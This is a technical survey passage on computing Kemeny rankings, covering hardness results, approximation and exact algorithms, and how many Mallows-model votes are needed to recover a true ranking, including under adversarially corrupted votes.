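Each link adds two more candidates, ℓ and r. The majorities are set so that ℓ adds less to the Kemeny score if at least one end of the link is on the left, and r adds less if at least one end is on the right. Both reductions occur exactly when the link runs between the two sides, so each cut link lowers the score by the same amount. We can therefore calculate the size of the largest cut from the lowest Kemeny score.

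At the switch for the link's first end, ℓ loses to a and beats the other five candidates. In abcdef, ℓ can go directly behind a without overruling any majority. In daebfc, d is ahead of a, so putting ℓ directly behind a overrules one majority, ℓ's over d, and putting ℓ first also overrules one, a's over ℓ.

A ranking must not be able to reduce disagreements on the links by breaking a switch. Peters therefore replaces each of the six candidates in a switch with M consecutive copies, where M is very large. Overruling a fourth majority inside a switch then adds M² disagreements, while a cut link removes only M.

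The last step produces all these majorities with three voters. Voters 1 and 3 list the switches in forward order and voter 2 lists them in reverse, which gives a 2 to 1 majority for the forward order. Voter 1 puts a link's two candidates inside the switch for the link's first end, voter 3 puts them inside the switch for its second end, and voter 2 puts them inside a switch halfway between. At each of these three switches, two voters have opposite preferences, so the third determines the majorities.

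For a network of ten points, the construction as written produces a profile with about five trillion candidates. That number still grows only polynomially with the number of points, as an NP-hardness proof requires, and smaller constants would probably work. But the theorem doesn't show whether three ordinary votes on 30 candidates are hard to combine.

### The Mallows centre and the two-thirds threshold

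Madarasi notes that finding the most likely centre of a Mallows model is NP-hard with only three votes, even when φ is known. Estimating φ precisely by maximum likelihood is no easier, because we could compute the lowest Kemeny score from a precise enough estimate.

Peters points out that two alternatives to the Kemeny ranking, the mean ranking and the ranking that minimizes the largest distance to any voter, are also NP-hard to find with three voters.

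These results concern worst-case profiles. The Kemeny ranking is usually much easier to compute when the votes come from a Mallows model, and Braverman and Mossel have an algorithm for that case that is fast with high probability.

The problem is also easy when voters agree strongly enough, and Madarasi found the exact threshold. Suppose that at least s of the n voters agree on every pair of candidates. If s is more than two thirds of n, the majorities can't form a cycle of three candidates, by Condorcet's count of the votes in a cycle. Any longer cycle in a tournament would imply a cycle of three, so there are no cycles, and the majorities form the only Kemeny ranking. If s is two thirds of n or less, the problem is NP-hard for every fixed number of voters from three upwards. With 99 voters, for example, the problem is trivial when every pair splits 67 to 32, but NP-hard in general when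 every pair splits 66 to 33.

Majorities of more than two thirds on every pair are sufficient to rule out cycles, but not necessary. Under the Mallows model, two alternatives that are adjacent in the central ranking appear in the correct order with probability 1/(1 + φ), which exceeds two thirds only if φ is below 0.5. At φ = 0.8 the probability is 0.56, so in a large group of voters some majorities will almost certainly fall short of two thirds. Even so, if the group is large enough, every majority will probably agree with the central ranking, and there will be no cycle.

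### Quick methods and their guarantees

If an exact answer takes too long, we can settle for a ranking whose score is provably not much higher than the lowest.

The simplest method is to pick one of the votes at random. Let r be a Kemeny ranking. The distance between two votes is at most the length of the detour through r:

d(vᵢ, vⱼ) ≤ d(vᵢ, r) + d(r, vⱼ).

Adding this up over all pairs of voters shows that the average Kemeny score of the votes is at most 2(1 − 1/n) times the score of r, so a random vote scores less than twice the minimum on average. Among the 13 voters, the votes abc, bca and cab score 14, 16 and 22. The average over all 13 ballots is 16, which is 14 percent above the lowest score.

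Another method quickly finds the ranking that minimizes Spearman's footrule, the total number of places by which candidates move between that ranking and the voters' rankings. The footrule is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance, so this ranking's Kemeny score is at most twice the lowest possible.

The Borda order also has a guarantee, which Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, list as a factor of 5, from work by Don Coppersmith and colleagues. They list a factor of 4 for Copeland's method, which counts pairwise wins. Copeland's method always puts a Condorcet winner first, and in Phung and Hamel's experience it tends to give lower Kemeny scores than the Borda order.

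Pivot sorting, from Ailon, Charikar and Newman, works like the standard sorting method quicksort. We pick a random candidate as the pivot, put everyone who beats it by a majority above it and everyone else below, and repeat the process within each group. The 25 voters prefer b to a, a to c, a to d, b to c, c to d and d to b, and the result depends on the first pivot:

| First pivot | Above it | Below it | Final ranking | Kemeny score |
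|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c, d | bacd | 60 |
| b | d | a, c | dbac | 77 |
| c | a, b | d | bacd | 60 |
| d | a, c | b | acdb | 65 |

Two of the four pivots give the Kemeny ranking. Pivot b does badly because it loses to d by only 3 votes, which puts d ahead of a and c, even though they beat d by 9 and 11 votes. The average score is 65.5. The Borda order, abcd, scores 61.

Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved that the expected score of pivot sorting is at most twice the lowest possible score. If we also draw one of the votes at random and keep whichever ranking has the lower score, the bound falls to 11/7 (about 1.57) times the lowest possible score.

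Linear programming lowers it further. For each ordered pair of candidates, let x(a, b) be 1 if a ranks above b and 0 otherwise. We want to minimize the total number of disagreements,

Σ N(b, a) × x(a, b), summed over all ordered pairs,

under two conditions:

- x(a, b) + x(b, a) = 1 for every pair, and
- x(a, b) + x(b, c) + x(c, a) ≤ 2 for every three candidates, so that no cycle remains.

If every x(a, b) must be 0 or 1, this is an integer program whose solution is a Kemeny ranking. If we also allow fractions between 0 and 1, it becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the Kemeny score, and is exact if the solution contains only whole numbers. Otherwise, we can run pivot sorting, placing a above the pivot b with probability x(a, b). The better of this ranking and a randomly chosen vote has an expected score of at most 4/3 of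 the lowest possible score.

In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy published an approximation scheme that, for any fixed ε above 0, finds a ranking with a score of at most 1 + ε times the lowest in polynomial time. If the lowest score is a sizeable share of all pairwise votes, the scheme can use a sampling method, whose error is small relative to all the votes and therefore also small relative to the score. If the lowest score is small, the scheme improves a good starting ranking by moving one candidate at a time, then cuts it in two and treats each part separately. The running time rises so steeply as ε shrinks that the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

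A guarantee that a ranking's score is within a factor of 2 of the best can be uninformative. When three voters split every pair 2 to 1, as in the hard profiles, any ranking disagrees with one or two of them on each pair, so every ranking meets the guarantee.

### Exact methods

Dynamic programming finds a Kemeny ranking without scoring every ranking. The best order for the candidates at the top doesn't depend on how we order those below them, so we can compute the lowest score for each set of candidates from the lowest scores for smaller sets, by trying each member in last place.

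For the 13 voters, ab costs 5 disagreements, ca costs 6 and bc costs 2. These are the better orders of the three pairs. The third candidate then goes last:

- ab followed by c costs 5 + 7 + 2 = 14.
- bc followed by a costs 2 + 8 + 6 = 16.
- ca followed by b costs 6 + 5 + 11 = 22.

The lowest total gives abc. With m candidates, there are 2ᵐ sets to consider instead of m! rankings. Twenty candidates give about a million sets, which is easy to handle, but 50 give about 10¹⁵.

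Dynamic programming has to consider fewer sets of candidates if the votes lie close together. Karpinski and Schudy (2010), in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness*, measure this closeness by OPT, the average distance of the votes from a Kemeny ranking. Their algorithm starts from the Borda order and calculates how far each candidate could be from its place in a Kemeny ranking. For any place in the ranking, only about √OPT candidates could belong on either side of it, so dynamic programming only has to consider sets that differ in those candidates. The running time is 2^O(√OPT) plus a polynomial in the number of candidates, whereas earlier algorithms needed 2^O(OPT).

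In *Faster FAST (Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)*, Feige (2018) describes a similar algorithm from 2009 for tournaments in which all margins are equal, as when three voters split 2 to 1 on every pair. If the majorities have no cycle, a candidate who loses to i others belongs in place i + 1. If a Kemeny ranking overrules k majorities, these predicted places differ from the places in that ranking by at most 2k in total, so few candidates can be far from their predicted places.

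For votes drawn from a Mallows model with fixed φ, OPT typically grows no faster than the number of candidates m, so Karpinski and Schudy's algorithm needs about 2^O(√m) steps. This is much better than 2ᵐ but still not polynomial.

Most people who want an exact answer give the integer program to a general-purpose solver. For 100 candidates, the program has 323,400 constraints to rule out cycles, and the running time can vary greatly between profiles.

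### Settling pairs before the search

We can often show that every Kemeny ranking must order certain pairs in the same way. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) develops a strong test of this kind. To illustrate the idea, the 25 voters have margins of 11 for c over d, 9 for a over d, 7 for b over c, 5 for a over c, 3 for d over b and 1 for b over a.

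1. Suppose a Kemeny ranking puts d above c. Moving d to just below c lowers the score by 11 for this pair and raises it by at most 3 for the others, because d beats only b. The original ranking therefore wasn't a Kemeny ranking, so c must be above d. By the same argument, a must be above d.
2. Suppose c is above b. Moving b to just above c gains 7 and loses at most 3, because only d beats b. So b must be above c.
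3. Since b is above c and c is above d, b is above d, against the majority.
4. Suppose c is above a. Moving a to just above c gains 5 and loses at most 1, because only b beats a. So a must be above c.
5. Only the order of a and b remains. Both stand above c and d, so they are neighbors, and the majority for b decides.

This gives bacd without any search, and proves that it is the only Kemeny ranking.

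To show that x must stand above y, we can consider moving x up or y down. Phung and Hamel combine the two moves. If some weighted average of their gains is positive, at least one of the moves must improve the ranking, even if we can't tell which. Their test looks for the weights that make this easiest to prove, whereas an earlier test by Robin Milosz and Hamel always weighted the two moves equally. Each settled pair limits which candidates can stand between others, so the next round may settle more pairs. The integer program is then needed only for the remaining pairs, and the candidates often fall into separate blocks that the solver can handle one at a time.

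### What the experiments found

In 2012 Alnur Ali and Marina Meilă compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms. They found that the best choice depended on whether the voters had strong consensus, weak consensus or none.

Phung and Hamel tested their method on 2,400 profiles drawn from Mallows models, with 100 candidates, 5 to 20 voters and φ (which they write as θ) between 0.75 and 0.98. They ran the tests on a laptop, with a 300-second limit for the solver. The method solved all but four profiles within the limit, and those four all had five voters and φ = 0.98.

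The standard solver Gurobi did equally well without the new test, so the test's benefit was speed. At φ = 0.85 and 0.9, settling pairs first made the solver 200 to 1,000 times faster on average, and finding those pairs took a few hundredths of a second. At φ = 0.98, the solver was 1.5 to 6 times faster.

With 100 candidates, a vote reverses on average only about 6 percent of the pairs at φ = 0.75, 15 percent at 0.9 and 39 percent at 0.98. Most of the test profiles therefore had a clear consensus, and the failures occurred in those with the least agreement and the fewest voters.

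For 500 candidates and ten voters, Phung and Hamel tested only the preparation, which took about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds:

| φ | Pairs settled | Average size of the largest remaining block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 12 |
| 0.85 | 99.5% | 39 |
| 0.90 | 98.7% | 155 |
| 0.95 | 95.0% | 498 |

Even when most pairs are settled, the problem may hardly break into smaller parts. At φ = 0.95, 95 percent of the pairs are settled, but the other 5 percent link almost all the candidates into one block.

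For real votes, Phung and Hamel used complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Only four of more than 5,300 profiles took longer than 300 seconds. One group of 199 profiles with fitted values of φ above 0.9 came from a set that averaged 307 candidates and 45 voters. Preparing these profiles, building the integer programs and solving them took 2.2 seconds on average, compared with about 41 seconds for building and solving them without the new test.

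Their paper of November 2026 deals with profiles where an exact solution takes too long. The method cuts the ranking into blocks of limited size, solves those blocks exactly and joins the results. Phung and Hamel give no running times for this experiment, but they report how close the rankings came. The results below are for 100 profiles in each row, with 50 candidates, φ = 0.9 and blocks of up to 16 candidates:

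| Voters | Average excess over the lowest score | Profiles with a Kemeny ranking found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9% | 41 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 26 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 77 |
| 15 | 0.08% | 83 |
| 20 | 0% | 100 |

An excess of 1.5 percent is small if we want a compromise, but it matters more if we want the most likely true ranking. Five such votes have a Kemeny score of very roughly 1,500, so 1.5 percent is about 20 extra disagreements. At φ = 0.9, each one multiplies the likelihood by 0.9, so the approximate ranking is only about an eighth as likely as the Kemeny ranking (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

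### The lower bound that lost its support

NP-hardness makes a polynomial method unlikely, but it doesn't tell us how slow the best method must be. Karpinski and Schudy wanted to know whether their running time of 2^O(√OPT) could be improved. They showed that, for tournaments with weighted arrows, time 2^o(√OPT) is impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. (The small o means that the exponent grows more slowly than √OPT.)

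This hypothesis, from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether we can make a list of conditions true by setting n variables to true or false, where each condition involves at most three variables. It states that the time needed grows at least like 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above 0. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that run in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

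Karpinski and Schudy's lower bound therefore no longer has any support. Their argument no longer rules out a faster algorithm for Kemeny rankings, though one may not exist. The hardness results for three or more voters are unaffected because they assume only that P and NP are different, which is still an open question.

A slightly weaker bound may survive. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, satisfiability problems of length L can't be solved in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it because they reduce the exponent by less than any fixed positive power of L. Brunner and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis holds and a 3-SAT problem of size s can be translated quickly into another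 problem whose parameter is at most about s^b, then that other problem can't be solved in time 2^O(parameter^(1/b−ε)), ignoring polynomial factors.

They don't discuss Kemeny rankings, but we can apply the rule to Karpinski and Schudy's chain of translations:

1. A 3-SAT problem with s variables and conditions in total becomes a vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest points that touch every link of a network. The network has a number of points proportional to s.
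2. Richard Karp's translation of 1972 turns this into a feedback arc set problem with twice as many points.
3. Treating every pair without an arrow as a tie gives a weighted tournament on the same points. OPT can't exceed the number of pairs, which is proportional to s².

So b = 2, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out time 2^O(OPT^(1/2−ε)) for every fixed ε > 0. If the hypothesis holds, the power ½ in Karpinski and Schudy's running time is still the best possible. But we can no longer exclude slightly faster running times, such as 2^(√OPT / log OPT).

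The same argument works for actual votes. McGarvey's construction turns the directed graph from step 2 into a profile with the same number of candidates and two voters per arrow, and the average distance still can't exceed the number of pairs. The situation is less clear for a fixed number of voters. Peters's three-voter construction would give a much weaker bound, because its number of candidates grows as the fifth power of the network's size.

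The refutation has no practical benefit for computing Kemeny rankings either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a 3-SAT problem with as many conditions as variables must be before the proved running time of Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods for counting its solutions. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, the problem must have about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

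## How many voters are needed to recover the true ranking, 2008 to 2026

With few votes, even an exactly computed Kemeny ranking may be wrong. If voters err independently according to the same Mallows model, the Kemeny ranking eventually matches the model's central ranking as votes are added. The number of votes needed depends mostly on φ and surprisingly little on the number of candidates.

### A number that is enough

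If the majority of voters orders every pair correctly, the central ranking is the only Kemeny ranking. The chance that Kemeny's rule fails to recover the central ranking is therefore at most the chance that some majority is wrong. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) bound this second chance in three steps.

1. A vote orders two neighbors in the central ranking correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ). The correct order therefore has an average advantage of δ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) per vote. Every other pair has a larger advantage.
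2. Score each vote on a pair as +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. Over n votes the expected total is at least nδ, and the majority fails only if the total is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms can stray from its expected value, puts the chance of this at no more than e^(−nδ²/2).
3. The chance that at least one of the m(m − 1)/2 majorities fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is called a union bound.

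To keep the total chance of error below ε, it is therefore enough to have

n ≥ (2/δ²) × ln[m(m − 1)/(2ε)].

With ten candidates and a 5 percent chance of error, the logarithm is ln 900, or 6.80. At φ = 0.5, δ is 1/3, so 18 × 6.80 gives 123 voters. At φ = 0.9, δ is 1/19, and the number rises to 4,912.

| Candidates | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 74 | 2,957 |
| 10 | 21 | 123 | 4,912 |
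| 100 | 35 | 208 | 8,306 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 291 | 11,637 |

Going from ten candidates to a thousand multiplies the number of pairs by about 11,000, but the number of voters needed by less than 2.4. For three candidates and φ = 0.62, the value estimated from the 13 votes in the running example, the formula gives 149 voters.

(The published proof has the exponent −2δ²n, which is four times too large for votes scored +1 and −1. It would give 35 voters for ten candidates at φ = 0.5. With 35 voters, each of the nine neighboring pairs still has about a 2 percent chance of a wrong majority, so the total is well over 5 percent. The logarithmic growth doesn't depend on this constant.)

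These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. If we sum binomial probabilities instead of using Hoeffding's inequality, we find that 59 voters are enough for ten candidates at φ = 0.5, and about 2,300 at φ = 0.9. We can't go much lower, because a Kemeny ranking never puts a candidate directly below one it beats by majority. A single wrong majority between neighbors in the true ranking therefore makes the Kemeny ranking wrong.

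### No rule needs fewer votes

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no voting rule recovers the true ranking from fewer Mallows votes than Kemeny's rule with random tie-breaking. They judge each rule by its accuracy on the true ranking for which it is least accurate, because a rule that always returned abc would be perfect whenever abc was the true ranking.

This doesn't follow from maximum likelihood alone, and they construct another noise model in which the maximum-likelihood rule needs more votes than necessary. For the Mallows model, they add up a rule's accuracy over all m! possible true rankings. A rule can return only one ranking for each profile, so the total is highest if it always returns the ranking that makes the profile most probable, as Kemeny's rule does. By symmetry, Kemeny's rule is equally accurate whichever ranking is true. Any other rule has no higher total, so it must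 do no better than Kemeny's rule for at least one true ranking.

They also show that logarithmic growth is unavoidable. Take the m − 1 rankings that differ from the truth by one swap of neighbors. A vote is at most 1/φ times as probable under the truth as under one of these, so n votes are at most φ⁻ⁿ times as probable. If a rule finds each of these rankings with probability at least 1 − ε when it is true, it must also return it by mistake with probability at least φⁿ(1 − ε). The mistakes can't add up to more than ε, so

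φⁿ(m − 1)(1 − ε) ≤ ε.

For ten candidates and ε = 0.05, this bound requires at least 8 voters at φ = 0.5 and 49 at φ = 0.9. It is far too low under heavy noise. At φ = 0.9, with fewer than about 970 voters, the majority misorders any given pair of candidates adjacent in the true ranking more than 5 percent of the time. Kemeny's rule and every other rule then fail at least that often.

### Which other rules keep up

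The calculation that gave 123 voters relied only on the fact that Kemeny's rule returns the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one. Caragiannis and colleagues call rules with this property pairwise-majority consistent. They include ranked pairs, Copeland's method, Slater's rule (which overrules as few majorities as possible, whatever their margins) and Schulze's method (which compares candidates through chains of majorities). The numbers in the table therefore hold for all of these rules. With that many votes, we can usually find the Kemeny ranking just by counting each candidate's pairwise wins.

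Plurality, which ranks candidates by their number of first places, needs far more votes than Kemeny's rule. The candidate in place i of the central ranking comes first in a vote with probability proportional to φⁱ⁻¹. With 20 candidates and φ = 0.5, one of the last two comes first in only about one vote in 350,000. Until that happens, neither has any first places, so plurality can't separate them. By the bound of Caragiannis and colleagues, plurality needs at least 157,000 votes to keep the chance of error to 5 percent, while 149 are enough for Kemeny's rule. The number of votes plurality needs grows exponentially with the number of candidates.

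Here plurality fails to order the bottom of the list. It is much better at finding the winner, because at φ = 0.5 the best candidate gets, on average, twice as many first places as the second best.

For the Borda count, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that on the order of m² ln(m/ε) votes are enough. The number needed is probably much smaller, because their proof allows for a single vote moving a candidate across the whole list, which Mallows votes almost never do.

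### When the noise is not exactly Mallows

As the number of votes grows without limit, every pairwise-majority consistent rule recovers the true ranking even under weaker assumptions about the noise than the Mallows model makes. Rankings closer to the truth in Kendall tau distance must be more probable, and equally distant ones must be equally probable, but the probabilities need not fall by a constant factor with each unit of distance.

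So does a second family, which includes the Borda count, plurality and Bucklin. These rules return a ranking whenever, for each pair and each j below m, more voters have the higher-ranked candidate among their first j places. No rule can belong to both families, as 11 votes are enough to show:

| Voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 4 | abc |
| 2 | bac |
| 3 | bca |
| 2 | cab |

Majorities prefer a to b by 6 to 5, a to c by 6 to 5 and b to c by 9 to 2, which gives the ranking abc. But b has more first places than a (5 to 4) and is more often in the top two (9 to 8), and c is behind both on each count. The second family must therefore return bac. Such conflicts become very unlikely with enough votes from a noise model of this kind.

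The result extends to some other distances. All pairwise-majority consistent rules recover the true ranking in the limit of many voters exactly when, for every pair of candidates, at least half of the rankings within any given distance of the truth order that pair correctly. Kendall tau, Spearman's footrule and the maximum displacement of any candidate all meet this condition. Kemeny's rule can therefore find the truth under noise for which it is not the maximum-likelihood estimator.

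But recovering the true ranking as the number of voters grows without limit is a weak reason to prefer a rule. Under the Mallows model, plurality also does so, given the 157,000 or more votes it needs, and so does the rule that returns the most common ballot.

### Finding the most likely ranking with few votes

When there are too few votes to recover the true ranking, majorities may form cycles, which makes the Kemeny ranking difficult to compute. In 2008 Braverman and Mossel gave an algorithm for the case with a single noisy comparison of each pair, and in 2009 they extended the approach to Mallows votes.

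The algorithm first sorts the candidates by their average position in the votes, which gives the Borda order. With high probability, each average is within a distance proportional to (ln m)/(θn) of the candidate's place in the central ranking. The algorithm then searches the rankings near the Borda order for the one with the lowest Kemeny score.

This works only if the Kemeny ranking is near the Borda order. Most of the proof shows that it is near the central ranking, and therefore near the Borda order. With high probability, for every pair of candidates at least some distance L apart in the central ranking, more than two thirds of the voters order the pair correctly. If the Kemeny ranking moved one candidate more than 32L places down, then T others, with T greater than 7L, must have crossed that candidate's original place in the same direction, and equally many must have crossed it the other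 way. Moving all the candidates back to the correct side of that place, without changing the order within each side, corrects at least T(T − L) pairs on which more than two thirds of the voters were right, and can do harm on at most 2TL closer pairs. The gain exceeds the loss, so the new ranking has a lower score, which is impossible because the Kemeny ranking has the lowest score.

If no candidate is more than k places from its position in the Kemeny ranking, we can search by cutting the list in half. Only candidates within k places of the cut could belong on either side, which leaves at most 2²ᵏ ways to divide them. The algorithm repeats this within each half and stores the best order for each possible set of candidates. The search takes about m × k² × 2⁶ᵏ steps. Since k grows only like log m, 2⁶ᵏ is a fixed power of m, so the running time is polynomial:

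m^(1 + O(α/(θn))) × 2^O(α/θ + 1/θ²) × log² m,

with a probability of failure below m^(−α), where we can choose α. As the number of votes n grows, the exponent of m approaches 1, and the time becomes almost proportional to the number of candidates.

The bound is less encouraging when θ is small. At φ = 0.5, 1/θ² is about 2, but at φ = 0.9 it is about 90, and 2⁹⁰ is about 10²⁷ before including the hidden constant. The proof's other constants are also large. At φ = 0.5 with α = 1, its bound on a candidate's displacement is more than 1,200 places, which doesn't narrow the search for a list of 1,000. Real displacements are much smaller. The theorem is evidence that Mallows profiles are easy in principle, but it doesn't give a practical algorithm.

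This result is consistent with the problem's worst-case hardness, because the algorithm may fail on profiles that a Mallows model rarely produces. In Peters's hard three-voter profiles, for example, many candidates are near the top of one ballot and near the bottom of another. This practically never happens when votes over many candidates are drawn from a Mallows model with a fixed φ below 1.

The most likely ranking can also be useful when it is not exactly right. Braverman and Mossel show that, for a fixed number of votes, its total displacement from the true ranking is proportional to m with high probability. The average candidate's displacement therefore does not grow with the length of the list, while the worst-placed candidate is off by a multiple of log m.

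### Voters who rank only some candidates

When there are too many candidates to rank in full, as in a streaming service's catalogue, each voter can rank a subset instead. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) describes this with the selective Mallows model, in which each voter receives a subset and ranks it according to a Mallows model on that subset alone, with the same φ for everyone. A voter given only the best and worst of ten candidates is therefore as likely to reverse them as to reverse two neighbors in the true ranking. At φ = 0.5, the voter reverses the best and worst one time in three, compared with less than one time in a hundred when ranking all ten.

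Suppose every pair of candidates appears together on at least a share q of the ballots. Each pair then gets at least qn comparisons, so the earlier argument applies with qn in place of n, and the required number of voters is 1/q times as large. If each voter ranks five of ten candidates and all pairs appear equally often, q is 2/9, and the requirement rises from 123 voters to about 550. If each voter compares only two candidates, it rises to about 5,500. The total number of pairwise comparisons is the same in all three cases.

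Fotakis and colleagues prove that any method needs a number of comparisons per pair that grows logarithmically with m, at least when q ≤ 1/2. Longer ballots reduce the number of voters needed, but they can't remove this requirement.

If we need only the top k candidates in order, and k is large enough, the number of votes is of order

ln(k/ε)/[q(1 − φ)²] + ln(m/ε)/(q²θk).

The first term comes from putting the top candidates in order, and the second from identifying which candidates belong near the top. As k grows, the second term shrinks, and the number of voters needed then depends mainly on k rather than on the total number of candidates.

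They also adapt Braverman and Mossel's algorithm. Average positions mean little when voters rank different subsets, so the adapted algorithm starts by counting, for each candidate, how many others beat it by a majority on the ballots that contain both. The exponent in the running time grows like 1/q⁴, which makes the algorithm too slow when pairs seldom appear together and there are few ballots.

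### Errors chosen by an adversary

All these results assume that voters' errors are independent. Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, drop this assumption and require only that the votes are at an average distance of at most t from the true ranking. Within that limit, an adversary may choose the errors.

If the votes are on average at most t from the true ranking, the Kemeny ranking is at most 2t from the true ranking. The Kemeny ranking minimizes the average distance to the votes, so its own average is also at most t. By the triangle inequality, its distance from the true ranking is at most the sum of these two averages.

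More voters don't improve this guarantee. If half of the voters report the truth and half swap its top two candidates, t is ½, and nobody can tell from the votes which half is right, even with a million voters. For an even number of voters and t up to (m/6)², Procaccia and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee a distance below 2t, rounded down. With ten candidates and φ = 0.5, a Mallows vote disagrees with the truth on an average of 7.3 of the 45 pairs. If that average is all we know, the Kemeny ranking could have 14 pairs wrong. If the errors are also independent, the Kemeny ranking of 123 votes will probably have every pair right.

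Kemeny's rule isn't always the best choice against an adversary. The optimal rule first finds all rankings within an average distance t of the votes, any of which could be the truth. It then returns the ranking whose maximum distance from these candidates is smallest. For the 13 voters and t = 1.25, the candidates are abc and bca, at average distances of 1.08 and 1.23. They are two swaps apart, so the Kemeny ranking abc could be wrong by two swaps. The optimal rule returns bac, which is one swap from each, although its own average distance from the votes exceeds 1.25 and so it can't be the truth.

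Procaccia and colleagues tested the optimal rule on online workers' rankings of four images by number of dots, and of four sliding puzzles by distance from the solution. When t was set to the true average error, the rule came closer to the correct ranking than all the familiar rules they tried, including Kemeny's. It still did better when t was somewhat too high, but not reliably when t was too low. In practice we would have to guess t, because calculating the average error requires knowing the correct ranking.

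### How many corrupted votes can a rule withstand?

In between are electorates where most votes follow a Mallows model but some are corrupt. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, from 2026, includes a simulation with 100 votes on eight candidates at φ = 0.5, in which 30 of the votes are replaced. The table gives the average distance between each rule's result and the true ranking over 100 trials:

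| Rule | Random replacements | Hostile replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Footrule | 1.04 | 1.26 |

Kemeny and Copeland are practically tied, and Borda does worse. Repeatedly swapping neighbors in the Borda order whenever a majority prefers the opposite order lowered its Kemeny score until it matched the minimum to two decimal places.

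*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* describes the hostile votes as exact reversals of the true ranking, but its results instead fit hostile votes drawn with φ = 0.5 around the reversed ranking. If the votes were exact reversals, the correct order of two neighboring items would get about 47 votes on average, all from the 70 honest voters, and the wrong order would get 53. Most majorities between neighboring items would then be wrong, and Kemeny's error would be several pairs rather than 0.58.

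In a very large electorate where a share b of the votes is corrupt, the correct order of two candidates adjacent in the true ranking still gets at least (1 − b)/(1 + φ) of all votes. This is a majority as long as b is below (1 − φ)/2, so Kemeny's rule tolerates any corruption below 25 percent of votes at φ = 0.5 but only below 5 percent at φ = 0.9.

The share of dishonest votes that the Borda count can withstand depends on the attack. With eight candidates and φ = 0.5, honest voters place the best candidate 0.64 places above the second best on average. A vote that exactly reverses the true ranking places the second best one place above the best, so such votes must make up 39 percent of the total to change the Borda order of the two. But if dishonest voters rank the second best first and the best last, a gap of seven places, 8 percent of the votes are enough.

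| Corrupt votes (eight candidates, φ = 0.5) | Kemeny fails above | Borda fails above |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reversals of the truth | 25% | 39% |
| Votes aimed at the top two | 25% | 8% |

Kemeny's rule is safer against a deliberate attack because each ballot counts only once on each pair, however far apart it places the two candidates. Random ballots are less harmful than an attack because they favor neither order, so they never overturn a majority in a large enough electorate. They do increase the number of voters needed. If 30 percent of the votes are random, the advantage per vote shrinks by 30 percent, and the number of voters sufficient for ten candidates at φ = 0.5 roughly doubles, from 123 to 250.

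## When votes do not fit one Mallows model: experiments and alternatives, 2013 to 2026

The guarantees about the number of voters hold only if most of the votes come from a Mallows model. Testing Kemeny's rule with real people requires questions that have known answers but that people often get wrong. Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, created two such tasks for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

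### Puzzles and dots

In one task, workers ranked four sliding puzzles (3 × 3 boards with eight numbered tiles and a gap) from fewest moves needed to solve them to most. The shortest solutions took d, d + 3, d + 6 and d + 9 moves, and the task got harder as d rose from 5 to 11. In the other task, workers ordered four pictures from fewest dots to most. The pictures had 200, 200 + x, 200 + 2x and 200 + 3x dots, and the task got harder as x fell from 9 to 3.

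Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of items per level and about 20 rankings of each set, or about 3,200 rankings per task. Workers earned ten cents per ranking.

Mao and colleagues drew random groups of ten voters and combined their rankings in five ways: plurality, Borda, maximin, Kemeny's rule and a method based on Thurstone's model, in which each voter perceives an item's true quality plus a normally distributed error. They repeated this with simulated votes. For the Mallows model, they generated 100,000 profiles at each noise level, with raw pairwise comparisons correct 55 to 67 percent of the time (φ from about 0.82 down to 0.49).

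In the simulations, plurality was the worst rule for finding the best item. Borda was usually the best of the simple rules, though Kemeny's rule did slightly better once raw comparisons were right more than 60 percent of the time. With human votes, Borda was consistently among the rules that most often misidentified the best item, and plurality was never the worst.

The simulations were a better guide to accuracy over the whole ranking. Plurality and maximin got noticeably more pairs wrong than the other methods on both simulated and human votes. On human votes, none of Kemeny's rule, Borda and the Thurstone method was clearly best.

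Mao and colleagues provide indirect evidence against a Mallows model of these votes. The model predicts the wrong order of the rules when the goal is to find the best item, but they did not formally test how well it fits the votes.

Unequal skill could explain this for the puzzles. Most workers compared them quickly in their heads, but some used pencil and paper, and a few wrote programs that found the exact answers. Suppose that each voter knows the true order of the four items with probability 0.3 and otherwise guesses. The best item leads the second best by an average of 0.3 points per vote under both plurality and Borda, because guesses favor neither item. But a single guess can change the Borda lead by up to three points and the plurality lead by only one. With ten such voters, the second-best item overtakes the best about 11 percent of the time under plurality, 17 percent in a majority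 vote between the two, and 27 percent under Borda.

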